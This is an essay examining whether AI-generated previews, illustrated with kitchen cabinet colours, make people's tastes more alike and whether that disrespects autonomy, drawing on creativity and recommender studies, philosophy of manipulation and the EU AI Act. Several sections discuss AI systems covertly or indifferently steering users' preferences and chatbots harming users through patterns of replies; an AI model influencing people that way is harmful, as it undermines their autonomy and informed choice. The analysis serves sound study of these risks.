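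This is a weak test, though. People easily agree with what they wrote themselves, and the old statement may anchor the new answer. When participants could edit their statements, 46.8% did, but the changes were usually small. The statements were also broad, so someone who wrote in 2023 that AI should be honest and helpful could still endorse this in 2025 after changing their mind about many specifics. The proportion who wanted personalized guidance did rise, from 42.2% to 49.8%. Kirk and colleagues also had no comparison group of people who had avoided AI, so the researchers cannot tell how preferences would have developed without it. People's wishes for a chatbot's behaviour may also be more stable than their taste in something they have never bought before.

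Another result from *PRISM-X* suggests that the question itself produced some of this agreement. Participants talked to four AI models, gave each a score from 0 to 100 and ranked them. The model with the highest score was also ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, even though participants gave both answers in the same session and about the same conversations. Scoring models is a different task from endorsing a statement, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. But if people's answers vary this much within one session, some homeowners would change their favourite kitchen between two surveys even if they had seen no previews.

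## Whether people become more alike and closer to the majority

Even if previews change what individuals want, the changes could go in all directions. The worry about majority taste requires them to make people more alike and also to move people toward what most already liked. One can happen without the other, as these invented numbers show:

| | White | Wood | Dark | Green | Chance that two people match |
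|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at first | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 36.5% |
| Preferences after a model shows mostly wood | 20% | 70% | 8% | 2% | 53.7% |
| Purchases after a model shows mostly white | 80% | 15% | 4% | 1% | 66.4% |

If the model shows mostly wood kitchens and people come to prefer them, their tastes become more alike, but far fewer of them prefer white, which used to be the most common favourite. If it shows mostly white kitchens, purchases may move toward that old favourite, with 80% of people buying white, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

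The studies below measured how similar people's stories and essays were, or how popular their choices were. None of them recorded a whole group's private preferences before and after the previews, which researchers would have to do to tell these cases apart.

### Similarity in what people make

In an influential early study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Doshi and Hauser then used a language model to turn each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how close that story was to the average of the others in its group.

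On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The stories that people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points from the least typical to the most typical, so these increases were about 11% and 9% of that range. Stories by people with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, so writers seem to have built on the ideas they saw. The increase was only slightly smaller with five ideas on offer than with one, though writers who could have five asked for only 2.55 on average.

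Another 600 people rated the stories. They found stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% more novel and 9% more useful than unaided stories, where "useful" meant suitable for the audience and likely to make a publishable book. Less creative writers gained the most and the most creative ones hardly at all, while the stories as a group became less varied. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which people acting in their own interest produce a worse result for the group. Similarly, a homeowner who loves their white kitchen has little reason to care that thousands of strangers have the same one.

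MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* describes the same pattern in later experiments with caption contests and collaborative storytelling. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (April 2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found that AI made people's work more alike, and that publication bias (the tendency for positive results to be published more often) did not explain the effect. A shorter paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a random piece of work made with AI would be closer to other people's work than a random piece made without it about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect.

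The effect was strongest when people proposed ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. Planning a kitchen is more like the transport problem because the room and the budget already rule out most ideas, so previews might make people's designs more alike than the average effect suggests. This is a guess, since most of the studies used text. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, adds that the review also covered essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Variety fell slightly in these works too, but there were few such studies, and other things may have changed over the same period.

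### Which majority people move toward

People can become more alike while moving away from the middle, so similarity scores don't show where they end up. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

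The AI versions made writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 characteristics. They also made writers' opinions seem more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. The confidence ratings show how both can happen. Writers who seemed unsure in their own words gained about 18 points with AI, while those who already seemed confident gained about 3, so the group bunched together toward its confident end rather than around its old average. This resembles the wood kitchens example, except that readers were judging how writers came across, and the writers' actual opinions may not have changed.

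*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) is the clearest test of which way suggestions shift people's writing. In the study, 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half of the participants received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

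With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 is the maximum. Indians could have moved toward the Americans' style, Americans toward the Indians', or both toward some other style. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The suggestions moved Indians 0.22 standard deviations toward the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans 0.12 standard deviations toward the Indians'.

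Both effects are small. Indian participants also took more of their text from the AI than Americans did (53% compared with 42%), so they might have moved further even if the suggestions had favoured neither country. Vocabulary provides better evidence of which group moved towards the other. Without AI, the Indian participants used a smaller variety of words than the Americans. With AI, their variety rose to the American level, while the Americans' variety stayed the same.

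The changes went beyond mentions of Western things. They also appeared in emails requesting leave, a topic that has little to do with national dishes or festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country from the email alone was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them. Indians writing about Diwali often described how they worshipped when they wrote without AI, but with AI they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings, which would fit almost any holiday.

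The favourites people named are the closest thing to a preference in this experiment, and they provide only weak evidence of an effect. The AI's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi, and 3 of the 36 who had suggestions did. If the suggestions had no effect, all three people who chose sushi would still have been in the group with suggestions about one time in five. The first suggested festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about it rose only from 12.5% to 13.9%. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity the AI suggested. People evidently ignored many suggestions that didn't fit them.

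The Indian participants moved toward the American majority, and as they did, they lost some of what they shared with other people in India.

### What agents choose and what people choose

*The Basic B*** Effect*, by Sandra Matz and colleagues, measures movement toward the majority more directly, because it records how popular each option was among other people. A set of choices counts as distinctive if the typical item in it is unpopular. The paper mostly studies AI agents that choose on a person's behalf, but one comparison involves people choosing for themselves.

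The first study used Facebook data collected between 2007 and 2012. For each of 1,000 American users, Matz and colleagues made pairs of pages that the person followed and asked GPT-4o to pick one page from each pair. They measured a page's popularity by its number of followers in the data; for example, the rapper Eminem had 12,353 and the singer Édith Piaf had 69. For comparison, they picked a page from each pair at random.

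A generic agent with no information about the user made choices that were 0.21 standard deviations less distinctive than random picks. The difference was 0.08 for a personalized agent, which had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a summary of their posts. These effects are small, but the user already followed both pages in every pair, which left little room for the agents to pull them toward the majority.

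In the second study, the agents had more freedom. Matz and colleagues asked 348 people to browse catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts and choose 10 to 15 items from each, which produced 12,097 choices. Agents then chose the same number of items for each person. The personalized agent worked from a summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations:

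| | Distinctiveness | Psychological diversity | Spread across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalized agent | +0.74 | −0.18 | about the same |

Psychological diversity in this study meant how much the descriptions of the chosen items differed from each other. The generic agent's choices were more diverse in this sense than people's but much less distinctive, as they would be if it chose the most famous titles in every genre. The large difference in distinctiveness isn't surprising, because an agent with no information about anyone has no basis for choosing differently for different people.

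The personalized agent's choices were more distinctive than people's own, which seems to count against the worry about majority taste, but a distinctive choice can still be wrong for the person. If a tool gave green kitchens to people who like white and white kitchens to people who like green, kitchens would stay varied overall, but these people would all have the wrong one. Items drawn at random from the catalogues were even more distinctive than the personalized agent's choices. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The main exception was agents that had seen what the person picked from the same catalogue.

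The comparison closest to a preview varied the order of the catalogue. Some people saw the items in random order, some saw them ranked by ChatGPT for their appeal to a general audience, and some saw them in an order tailored to them. People who saw the general ranking chose items that were slightly more popular than those chosen by people who saw a random order, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The tailored ranking had a somewhat larger effect in the same direction, which was significant (p = 0.03).

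The result for the general ranking counts against the view that previews pull people toward majority taste. If putting popular options first makes little difference to what people choose, a model could show white kitchens first without much harm, as long as it then showed wood, dark and green ones. The danger would then be in leaving options out, which developers could reduce by showing more.

However, all 150 items stayed visible in this study, so participants who disliked the films at the top could scroll past them, but a homeowner shown only four pictures of white kitchens can't scroll to a green one. Participants also chose at least ten items from each catalogue, so they could add a popular film without giving up an obscure favourite, whereas most people choose only one kitchen. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that includes both no effect and an effect twice as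 large as the one observed.

### What happened with recommenders

Companies have tested recommenders on far larger groups of people. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed an experiment with 1.1 million users of a large North American retailer's website. Some saw recommendations based on what similar customers had viewed or bought, and others saw none. The recommendations concentrated sales on popular products, but the range of products each person bought did not always shrink and could even grow.

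Individual variety can rise while the group's variety falls. Suppose four people each consume a different item, A, B, C or D, and a recommender then leads all four to consume both A and B. Each person now consumes two items instead of one, but the group as a whole consumes two different items instead of four. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, had already found this pattern in simulations. Lee and Hosanagar's analysis of purchases supports this explanation. Recommendations helped people explore new products, but similar people explored the same ones.

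Niche products sold better with recommendations than without them, but they lost market share because popular products gained more. If sales of a white cabinet rise from 100 to 150 and sales of a green one from 10 to 12, the green one's share falls from 9.1% to 7.4%, although more people buy it. The share of green kitchens could therefore fall even if previews help some people discover that they like green.

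Holtz, Carterette and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Spotify in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020). Their experiment covered about 850,000 subscribers who had never played a podcast on the service. Half saw ten podcasts popular with people of their age, gender and country. The rest saw ten that a program selected using their music history. Personalization increased podcast listening by 28.90%. It reduced the variety of podcasts each person listened to by 11.51%, but increased the variety across the group by 5.96%.

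Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in the setting, the algorithm and the measure of variety could explain the contrast with the retailer. The baselines also differed, because the retailer compared recommendations with no recommendations, whereas Spotify compared personalized recommendations with a list of hits. An image model with no information about its user is more like the list of hits. One with a record of the user's taste is more like Spotify's personalized system, and could preserve differences between people while showing each of them a narrower range. Matz and colleagues found a similar trade-off with agents. People who buy only one kitchen would not notice this narrowing in what they own, because it would affect only the designs they never considered.

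The results can also depend on when researchers measure them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes a simulation, based on shopping and music data, in which companies keep retraining recommenders on what users choose. Individuals consumed a wider variety when people followed recommendations more often. But when the level of use was held constant, each person's variety consistently fell over time. Researchers running a short study could therefore conclude that previews broaden people's choices even if years of use would narrow them.

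### Whether the similarity lasts

People may become more alike while they use a tool and less alike again when they stop. This seems to have happened in an experiment on Spotify. Personalized podcast recommendations also affected what people played from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, so the recommendations did more than make certain podcasts easier to find. But the effects faded quickly after the experiment, and people went back to listening much as they would have without it.

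Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, found signs that similarity in people's ideas lasts longer. They gave 61 students creative tasks every day for a week. On the first and last days everyone worked alone, and on the five days between, 31 of the students used ChatGPT. A month later, all of them did one more task without it. In the simpler tasks, students listed creative uses for everyday objects, and Liu and colleagues measured how similar their ideas were on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

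| | Without ChatGPT | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (everyone alone) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Day 4 (one group with ChatGPT) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Day 7 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 (everyone alone) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The ChatGPT group's advantage in creativity was gone by day 7, the day after the students stopped using the tool, but some of the similarity among their ideas remained. Liu and colleagues conclude that the similarity persists, but the remaining gap is small, and a few students who happened to think alike could have produced much of it. Oddly, the gap was larger on day 30 than on day 7. Another measure, of how widely the ideas were spread, showed narrowing on day 30 but not on day 7.

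De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that some similarity carried over to later tasks, but Dolan notes that few studies had tested this and that the conclusion is tentative. Students who keep having similar ideas may have learned a way of answering without coming to like those ideas more.

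## The view that shaping preferences this way disrespects autonomy

Suppose a preview does change what a homeowner wants, from green kitchen cabinets to white. The preview could have harmed the homeowner's welfare or reduced their autonomy, or its maker could have failed to respect that autonomy, and each of these can happen without the others. People who freely choose a kitchen and then hate it are worse off, but nobody has interfered with their autonomy. People lose autonomy when they become less able to work out what they want and act on it, which a concussion can cause without anyone disrespecting them. Disrespect is a fault in how one party treats another, so a cabinet maker who rigs a preview tool to sell white doors disrespects even the customer who ignores the pictures and orders green.

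Most philosophical work on this subject concerns advertising, recommender systems and upbringing. Four arguments from this work could also apply to previews, and they lead to different conclusions about the kitchen example.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Persuasion offers people reasons they can assess, and coercion leaves them only one sensible option, but both happen in the open. The targets of manipulation are unaware of it and could not easily detect it even if they tried to understand their own decision. The weaknesses include anchoring and the tendency to follow the crowd, and showing someone previews of four white kitchens could exploit both.

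According to Susser and colleagues, manipulation can lead people to pursue goals they haven't chosen, or to act for reasons that aren't their own. The harm is to the process of deciding, so it remains even when the result is good. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own apartment, even if a decorator would do it better, so that they reflect his own taste. If a tool secretly steered a homeowner to the perfect kitchen, the homeowner would still have lost some control over the choice. Susser and colleagues think a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, so they don't conclude that manipulation is always wrong.

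The cabinet maker's rigged tool fits this definition well, but an ordinary preview doesn't, because nobody intends it to steer anyone. Its influence may still be hidden, since people rarely notice a slant in what an AI suggests. Susser and colleagues add that people stop paying attention to a familiar technology and see only what it shows them. A harder case is a developer who knows that a model makes too many white kitchens but doesn't fix it because users rarely complain. The definition doesn't cover this developer, who foresees the influence but doesn't aim at it, and that seems too lenient.

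Dropping the requirement of intention would make the definition far too broad. Many influences on people's decisions go unnoticed, such as the light in a showroom or the kitchen they grew up with, and in most of these cases nobody is manipulating them.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the requirement of secrecy instead. In one example, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She had not planned to have children and knows why she is seeing the advertisements, but she still begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, which puts the burden of preventing it on victims. Susser and colleagues can reply that a manipulator whose target notices has still attempted manipulation and can be blamed for that.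 This reply doesn't cover Zaire's case, because the advertisements work on her even though she knows why she is seeing them.

If Klenk is right, showing people a set of kitchens could sometimes be disrespectful even if the set were labelled "popular styles". Susser and colleagues also doubt that notices are enough, because people would need to know who is influencing them, how and why.

### Careless influence

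Klenk's own definition doesn't depend on secrecy. Someone acts manipulatively if they

- aim to make a person do, think or feel something by a certain method, and
- don't care whether the method shows the person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Klenk at first called such influence "careless" but in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) prefers "indifferent", because many manipulators plan carefully and are indifferent only to whether they show people reasons. On this view, a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes is manipulative.

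The definition can also apply to software that has no intentions. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) treats the function of a design as its aim. The function of a video site's recommendations is to keep people watching, and the system picks whatever does so, whether or not viewers have any reason to watch it. A company that lets an automated test choose whichever web page sells the most can likewise end up with a manipulative design that nobody intended.

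This fits previews better than the idea of hidden influence does. A model trained on people's ratings makes white kitchens partly because raters like familiar pictures, not to help a particular homeowner see why white would suit them. The pictures may still reveal a reason, such as that white cabinets brighten a small room, but that isn't why the model made them. Klenk suggests comparing what a system shows with what it would show if its purpose were to reveal reasons. A kitchen tool with that purpose would probably show the same room in several colours and mention cost and upkeep, rather than show four white kitchens.

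But Klenk's definition also requires an aim, so it excludes purely accidental influence. Developers train image models to make pictures that people like. They don't usually train them to make people want white kitchens, and a person can like a picture of a white kitchen without wanting one at home. If the aim is only to please users, a change in their taste is a side effect. But a shop that trains its tool on sales aims to make people buy, so the definition clearly applies.

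The definition seems to apply to shop windows too, at least when the shopkeeper chooses whatever display brings in the most people. It may even apply to someone who dresses up for a job interview purely to make a good impression. Klenk uses that example to show that another account of manipulation is too broad, but it is also a problem for this definition. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI might count as manipulative, in which case the label couldn't be used to distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

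On Klenk's account, manipulation isn't wrong by definition, so Klenk can avoid condemning shop windows. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and Klenk suspects this is usually permissible. But if manipulation can be harmless, calling a preview manipulative doesn't show that it disrespects anyone.

Previews could be worse than shop windows because people rely on them differently. Passers-by know that a shop wants to sell them something, and they can look in the next window. A homeowner who uses a preview tool to work out what they want is treating it more like an adviser. An interior designer who showed every client the same white kitchen because few clients complained would be letting them down. Tarsney argues more generally, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we usually apply to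 people. The argument from carelessness is therefore fairly strong against a tool that a company offers as a design adviser, but weak against a general image model that someone asks for a picture of a kitchen.

Good intentions would not necessarily excuse the adviser. Klenk (2025) notes in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that influence meant to benefit people can still be manipulative. A tool that showed people only white kitchens to protect their homes' resale value would be an example, unless it told them about resale value and let them decide.

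Manipulation may also leave a person's autonomy intact. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine an app that prompts people to question every goal they have adopted from society. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends, trains for a triathlon, and fully approves of her new life. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous even though the app has manipulated her. The example isn't fully convincing, because an app that helps people examine their reasons hardly seems indifferent to reasons. But their main point doesn't depend on this example. Whether a technology reduces people's autonomy is partly a factual question, which calling the technology manipulative doesn't answer.

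### Where a preference comes from

Instead of asking how a company behaved, we can ask how the homeowner came to prefer white. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, starts from the observation that nobody is entirely self-made, because everyone's values and preferences have outside causes. The question is which causes leave a preference a person's own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's answer. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

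1. they did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention;
2. their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. their self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Suppose two homeowners learn that they came to like white kitchens because a model showed them four, and that it did so because such pictures are common. One doesn't mind, since their taste would otherwise have come from friends' houses and magazines. The other says they would have insisted on seeing more colours if they had known. On Christman's account, the new preference is autonomous for the first homeowner but not the second, although both saw the same pictures.

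Christman accepts that the answer can vary in this way. For any process of forming preferences, however strange, Christman can imagine someone who would autonomously want their choices formed by it. A homeowner who asks for "whatever most people like" has done something similar. The account therefore doesn't settle whether previews in general disrespect autonomy, but it does give developers a reason to tell users about the slant beforehand. Developers can't know which users would object, but if they tell everyone, the users who object can ask for something else.

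One difficulty is that the person judging the process has already been through it, so someone who now loves white kitchens may be content with whatever led them there. Christman's condition about self-reflection deals with extreme cases such as hypnosis. Seeing four pictures doesn't stop anyone from thinking, but it may keep them from considering green. If that were enough to inhibit self-reflection, most catalogues would inhibit it too. Quante (2013) reports in *Autonomous by Default* that Christman has since argued that people need not identify with a desire, as long as they are not alienated from it, a change Quante criticizes. A mild new liking for white would easily pass this test of non-alienation.

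In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster examined a more specific way in which preferences go wrong. People form adaptive preferences by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they think they can get. His model is the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them.

An option that a model never shows isn't necessarily unavailable in this sense. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, explains that what matters is a person's belief that they can't have something. This separates three homeowners who end up preferring white:

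- One wanted green, concluded from the pictures that green would not work in a small room, and then decided that green kitchens are ugly anyway. This is the fox's mistake, and it is worse here because the grapes were within reach. One more word in the prompt would have produced a green kitchen.
- Another had never thought about green. They had no desire to give up and no belief that green was unavailable, so their preference isn't adaptive, however narrow the pictures were.
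- The last knew that green was possible but grew fond of white after seeing a lot of it. This preference came from familiarity and not from a belief about what was available.

Deliberately adjusting to a limit is a different case, which Elster calls character planning and doesn't regard as a threat to autonomy. A homeowner who finds that green cabinets cost twice as much as white ones may decide to learn to like white, and would know why their taste had changed.

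Colburn argues that Elster never properly explains why adaptive preferences are bad. Elster treats preferences as autonomous if they weren't formed in faulty ways, so he can't use autonomy to show which ways are faulty. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. Influence undermines this when it is covert in a strict sense, meaning that it could not explain the preference if the person knew about it. If a fox realized he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could not go on believing they were sour.

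This test is harder to meet than it sounds, because Colburn sees no threat to autonomy in the many preferences people form without noticing, such as a desire for food when they are hungry. The homeowner who decided that green was ugly would probably change their mind on learning that green had been possible all along. The one who grew fond of white could say, "I like it because I've seen so much of it," and go on liking it, as people do with the food of their childhood. Colburn's argument therefore counts against previews if they work by making other options seem impossible, but not if they work mainly through familiarity.

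### One source for millions of people

A model could also threaten independence on a large scale even if no single user has a complaint. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated in February that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and the number has grown since. A showroom with a slant toward white affects its own visitors, but a widely used image model with the same slant could affect kitchens in many countries at once, and its developer could change the slant for everyone by adjusting one setting.

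*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbots that behave like caring companions can harm a single user over time through a pattern of exchanges, even when each reply is acceptable. The same reasoning could apply to many users who each see an unobjectionable white kitchen.

One form of the argument concerns the options people can learn about. Susser and colleagues reject the idea that autonomous people decide in isolation, because society gives them the range of options they choose from. Suppose a homeowner knows ten other households, whose kitchens are a random sample. If 5% of kitchens are green, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten is green. If the share falls to 1%, the chance falls to about 10%. People who never use AI would then be less likely to find out that they like green.

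Another form of this view is that shaping people's preferences makes their agreement less useful as evidence. If 1,000 households come to prefer white kitchens through their own experience, this is some evidence that white kitchens are pleasant to live with. If they all took the preference from the same model, their agreement is much weaker evidence. This would matter more for political opinions than for kitchen colors. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation threatens democracy because democratic institutions are supposed to reflect decisions that people have made independently.

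But tastes can be independent of each other, meaning that they have different causes, and people can be independent in governing their own lives. A thousand people who knowingly follow the same designer have lost only the first kind of independence. It is also unclear who would have been disrespected, since nobody has a right to neighbours whose kitchens differ. The argument from scale works better as a reason to preserve variety, much as a city might protect its old buildings, than as a complaint anyone could make on their own behalf. It also depends on different models and prompts having the same slant, and the evidence on that is mixed.

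### What European law prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. A system falls under the ban only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
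- It thereby causes them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to that person, to someone else or to a group.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in 2025, though they don't bind the courts. The Commission interprets the Act as covering manipulation that the provider didn't intend, because a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The influence doesn't have to be secret either. The Act's introductory text also covers techniques that people are aware of but can't resist, so Zaire's awareness of the advertisements wouldn't in itself rule out her case. On both points the law is closer to Klenk's view than to that of Susser and colleagues.

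An ordinary kitchen preview would still almost certainly be legal. It is hard to call answering a vague request with a common style a purposefully manipulative technique, even if the model learned to do it from people's ratings. The preview may lead a homeowner to buy a white kitchen instead of a green one. But they could have typed "green" at any time, and they usually have months to talk to builders and visit showrooms, so the preview has hardly impaired their ability to make an informed decision. The ban also concerns behaviour, so it doesn't cover a change in taste that never affects a decision.

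The requirement of significant harm is an even bigger obstacle. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A white kitchen that its owner likes involves no such harm. A loss of variety across a population doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. A loss of autonomy isn't enough by itself under this provision, although Susser and colleagues regard it as the more fundamental harm. Even the cabinet maker's rigged tool might escape the ban if customers ended up with decent kitchens at a fair price. EU consumer law would be more likely to apply, because it prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm.

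Surgery is the more plausible case. Suppose a clinic tuned a simulator to make patients dissatisfied with their noses and told them that its flattering pictures were realistic forecasts. Some patients would have operations they would otherwise have refused, which carry physical risks and are hard to reverse. This case could meet every condition. A simulator that accurately showed average results and labelled them as averages would not meet them all.

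## The view that influence on preferences can respect autonomy

Playing a friend an unfamiliar record may change their taste in music for life, and hardly anyone would call this disrespectful. Defenders of previews can say the same about showing a homeowner pictures of white cabinets that lead them to prefer white. They can argue that nobody can present options without influencing people, and that whether a taste is someone's own depends on how they regard it now, whatever caused it. The defence needs both claims, because an unavoidable influence can still leave people with tastes they wish they didn't have.

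### Influence that nobody can avoid

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, imagine the director of a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever food comes first in the line. Something has to come first, and the director could decide what in four ways:

- put first whatever she thinks is best for the customers
- choose the order at random
- choose the order that would make customers as obese as possible
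- give customers what she thinks they would choose on their own

If the order affects what customers pick, they may have no independent choice for the director to copy, so the last option may not be possible, even though it sounds the most respectful. Sunstein and Thaler therefore recommend the first option, as long as customers can still take anything they like.

A preview tool is in a similar position, because a picture of a kitchen has to show some colour. Asking the user about colour first doesn't avoid the problem, since the question has to list the colours in some order. Sunstein and Thaler add that making people choose also imposes on those who would rather not choose.

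They also show how much a starting point can matter. When one company enrolled new employees in its retirement plan automatically, instead of waiting for them to sign up, initial participation rose from 49% to 86%. In New Jersey, the standard car insurance policy left out the full right to sue, and only about 20% of drivers paid extra for it. In Pennsylvania, the standard policy included that right, and 75% of drivers kept it. These figures measure what people chose and don't show that anyone's preferences changed, since a driver who keeps the standard policy may never have thought about the right to sue.

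Another of their examples suggests that typical options can suit people well. Employees compared the retirement incomes they could expect from three investment portfolios, without knowing that one was their own and the others matched the average and median choices of their colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one. But most people want much the same thing from a pension, while their tastes in kitchens vary.

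The argument from inevitability shows that we can't demand previews with no influence, but it doesn't justify any particular influence. One option on the director's list is an order that makes customers obese, and having to pick some order wouldn't excuse picking that one. Similarly, a tool has to show some colour, but it doesn't have to show white four times.

People also want different things from a cafeteria than from a kitchen preview. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) distinguishes between helping people reach goals they already have and steering them towards goals that someone else thinks better. Most customers want to be healthy, so a director who puts the salad first can claim to be helping them. But liking green cabinets is not a mistaken way of pursuing some other goal, so a developer who changes that preference cannot claim to be helping in the same way. Choosing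 at random, which Sunstein and Thaler dismiss for food, is much more reasonable for colours.

The freedom to choose something else also means less in a preview. Cafeteria customers who walk past the salad can see the desserts, but a homeowner shown four white kitchens has to think of green before asking for it.

Some influence is also easy to avoid. An app doesn't have to show pictures of new kitchens to someone who asked how to fix a tap. In lectures at Yale in 2012, Sunstein treated optional paternalism as a separate case and argued that objections to it depend on facts that vary by setting. Nudges are ways of presenting options that steer people without removing any. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, Enoch finds a tension with autonomy in even the best nudges, but doesn't conclude that all nudges are wrong.

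### Approving of one's own preferences

Every taste has outside causes, as Christman observed, so outside causes alone can't make a taste someone else's. The other half of the defence is that whether a taste is a person's own depends on their attitude to it.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between what people want and what they want to want. Two drug addicts, for example, might have equally strong cravings, but one hates the craving and wishes it didn't move him to take the drug, while the other is glad it does. Both have a first-order desire for the drug, but they have opposite second-order desires about that desire. According to Frankfurt, only the unwilling addict is driven by a force other than his own.

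The same distinction applies to milder desires. One homeowner may like white kitchens and be content with that taste, while another likes them but wishes for a less conventional taste. On Frankfurt's account, only the second homeowner's preference is in any way alien to them. Frankfurt later added that it doesn't matter what caused a person to identify with a desire, so the difference would remain even if both preferences came from the same four pictures.

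An obvious objection is that outside influences can also change second-order desires. Someone who sees enough ordinary kitchens may come to approve of having ordinary tastes, and it isn't clear why this approval should be more their own than their liking for white. Many people also have no opinion about their taste in cabinets, so Frankfurt's test is hard to apply to them.

For Gerald Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's desires and either accept them or try to change them in the light of higher values. He judges it over long stretches of a life, so a taste acquired from four preview images would barely affect it, provided the person could still question the taste. He also requires "procedural independence": manipulation or deception must not have distorted the reflection itself. A homeowner who approves of preferring white kitchens only because a tool misrepresented the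 resale value of green ones would fail this condition.

Dworkin's condition makes the account more plausible, but it also makes it depend partly on the past, because we can't know whether a person's reflection was independent without knowing what influenced it.

### Wanting to want something new

People sometimes set out to change their own tastes. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and one of her examples is a student who takes a course to learn to appreciate classical music. The student can't yet hear what is good about the music, so she can't be acting on a full understanding of its value. Callard argues that she can still be acting rationally, because she has a partial sense of the value and expects to understand it better later, even if for now she also needs the prospect of a good grade to keep her listening. A teacher who changes her taste helps her do what she set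 out to do.

A homeowner might likewise ask for ten unfamiliar kitchens in the hope of becoming more adventurous, and a tool that kept matching their existing taste wouldn't help them do that. But most people who ask for a picture of a kitchen haven't asked to start liking white ones. Aspiration therefore justifies influence that people seek, in roughly the direction they seek it, but does little to justify a slant they didn't know about.

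L. A. Paul, whose 2014 book started much of the recent debate, considers choices that change people in ways they can't foresee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such experiences teach people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and change their core preferences and goals. Becoming a parent is a common example. People can't base this choice on what they will later value, because they don't know what that will be. Paul suggests that they can instead ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, presents the related thought that living with the preferences our choices produce can teach us something even if it makes us worse off.

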